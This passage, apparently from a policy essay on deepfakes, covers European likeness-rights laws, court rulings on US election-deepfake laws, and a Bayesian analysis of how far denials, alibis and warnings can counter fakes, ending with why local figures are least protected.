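The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the Danish draft requires consent to publish a realistic imitation of a person and protects people for 50 years after their death. In practice, the draft is meant to make unauthorised imitations illegal content, so that people can report them to platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Cyprus created a similar right in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

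The Danish draft exempts satire, parody and criticism of people in power. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) notes that this exemption is lost if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill keeps both the exemption and its limit.

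The limit matters because satire usually exaggerates something the audience already believes about its target. Many fakes that fit a person's reputation could therefore pass as satire, and a sincere joke can become deceptive when someone reposts it without its context. The Danish wording lets authorities consider the harm, but they must then judge how dangerous a joke about a minister is, even though the government has an obvious interest in the answer.

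### Election laws and free speech

Thirty-one American states have passed laws on election deepfakes (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026, *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*). Several have run into trouble in court.

In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One required platforms to remove such deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The other let people sue over deceptive AI content about campaigns and exempted satire only if it was labeled. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that Mendez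 accepted the aim of protecting elections but found that the law both censored and compelled speech.

Montana required disclaimers on negative political advertisements made with AI. In September 2026 a federal judge found the law probably unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the order protects only one political committee and a former legislator.

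Minnesota's ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections remains in force. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend it because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask. X has also challenged the ban. FindLaw reports that a judge dismissed part of that challenge in December 2025 while the rest continued. Neither decision settled whether the ban violates free speech.

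Powers Gardner and Cleland think legislators are mistaken to define a technology and ban it. A narrow definition lets forgers switch to another tool, and a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. The two would instead punish narrow kinds of deception. This would also cover the cheapfake of Ursula von der Leyen, which misled viewers about as well as the AI version did. But proving deception takes time, and a fake posted two days before a vote will have had its effect long before a trial.

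Likeness laws also miss some election fakes. Powers Gardner and Cleland cite a report by Los Angeles County's registrar that people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting in California's June primary to support claims of fraud. Such a video fits what many viewers already suspect about elections, and it may show no identifiable person who could demand its removal.

### Denials, alibis and early warnings

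The quickest remedy is for the person to say that the video is fake. Most experiments on denials have tested false denials of genuine video, which had mixed success, and there is little direct evidence on truthful denials of deepfakes.

Bayes' rule suggests who should benefit from denials. Assuming that people always deny fakes, the table shows the probability a viewer should give to a video being fake after the person shown denies it, depending on how often the viewer expects that person to deny genuine recordings too.

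| Genuine embarrassing recordings this person would deny | Viewer who was 80% sure the video was real | Viewer who was 95% sure the video was real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 51% |
| 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 90% | 22% | 6% |

A bad reputation therefore makes a fake easier to believe, which moves the viewer towards the right-hand column, and makes the person's denial easier to dismiss, which moves the viewer down the table. Ng's finding that people gave trusted politicians the benefit of the doubt is consistent with this.

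To refute a fake, someone with a poor reputation for honesty needs evidence that doesn't rest on their word. Suppose that a news agency's footage shows the senator in another city at the time, and that such footage is 100 times more likely to exist if the bribe video is fake. A viewer who was 95% sure that the video was real should then be 84% sure that it is fake, whatever they think of the senator's honesty. Lead Stories used agency photographs of the actual head table to refute the fake that put Jeff Bezos there.

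An alibi also shows what really happened, which a bare warning does not. Officials can prepare alibis by publishing complete, signed recordings of their speeches, so that anyone can compare a suspicious clip with the original. There is no original to publish for remarks supposedly made in private, so forgers can choose private settings.

Even a successful denial may not restore a reputation, and the evidence is mixed on whether fact-checks can. A denial also spreads the accusation to people who never saw the fake.

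In early March 2022, Ukraine's government warned the public that Russia might be preparing a deepfake of Zelenskyy surrendering. When the video appeared two weeks later, Zelenskyy posted a reply the same day, and few people seem to have believed the fake. The case doesn't show how much the warning helped, because the video was crude and its message contradicted everything he had been saying. A better-made fake of Zelenskyy announcing a local retreat would have been a harder test of the warning.

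A specific warning should cause less distrust of real videos than the general warnings that Ternovski and colleagues tested, because it gives people a reason to doubt one scene rather than every video of the president. It works only if someone can predict the fake, which is easier for a surrender in wartime than for the many ordinary things a politician might plausibly do. A politician who knows that a real, embarrassing recording exists can also misuse such a warning by telling the public to expect a deepfake.

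Corrections given afterwards may last longer than early warnings. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed people true and false headlines and told them whether each was true before, while or after they read it. A week later, those told afterwards made 25.3% fewer mistakes than people who had received no corrections, compared with 8.6% fewer for those told while reading and 5.7% fewer for those told beforehand. These were reliable verdicts from researchers, not denials from an interested party, but the result suggests that an early warning cannot replace a prompt correction.

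### Who is least protected

Local figures lack most of these defences. A head teacher or town councillor has no archive of speeches to train a detector on, and strangers who see the fake don't know the person well enough to notice that it is out of character. Local figures also find it harder to prove they were elsewhere.

If the eleven people in the toast picture had really met, the chance that an agency would have published a photograph might be 99%. A viewer who was 80% confident that the picture was real and then found no other photograph should drop to 4%. If a councillor had really met a property developer for dinner, the chance of a second photograph might be 5%, so a viewer who was 80% confident in a picture of that dinner should drop only to 79% after finding none.

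In January 2024 a recording spread that seemed to capture the principal of a high school near Baltimore making racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats and left his post while the school district investigated. In April the police announced that the recording was AI-generated and arrested the school's athletic director. A president's staff could have answered with original footage within hours, but the principal had no evidence that a private conversation had never taken place.
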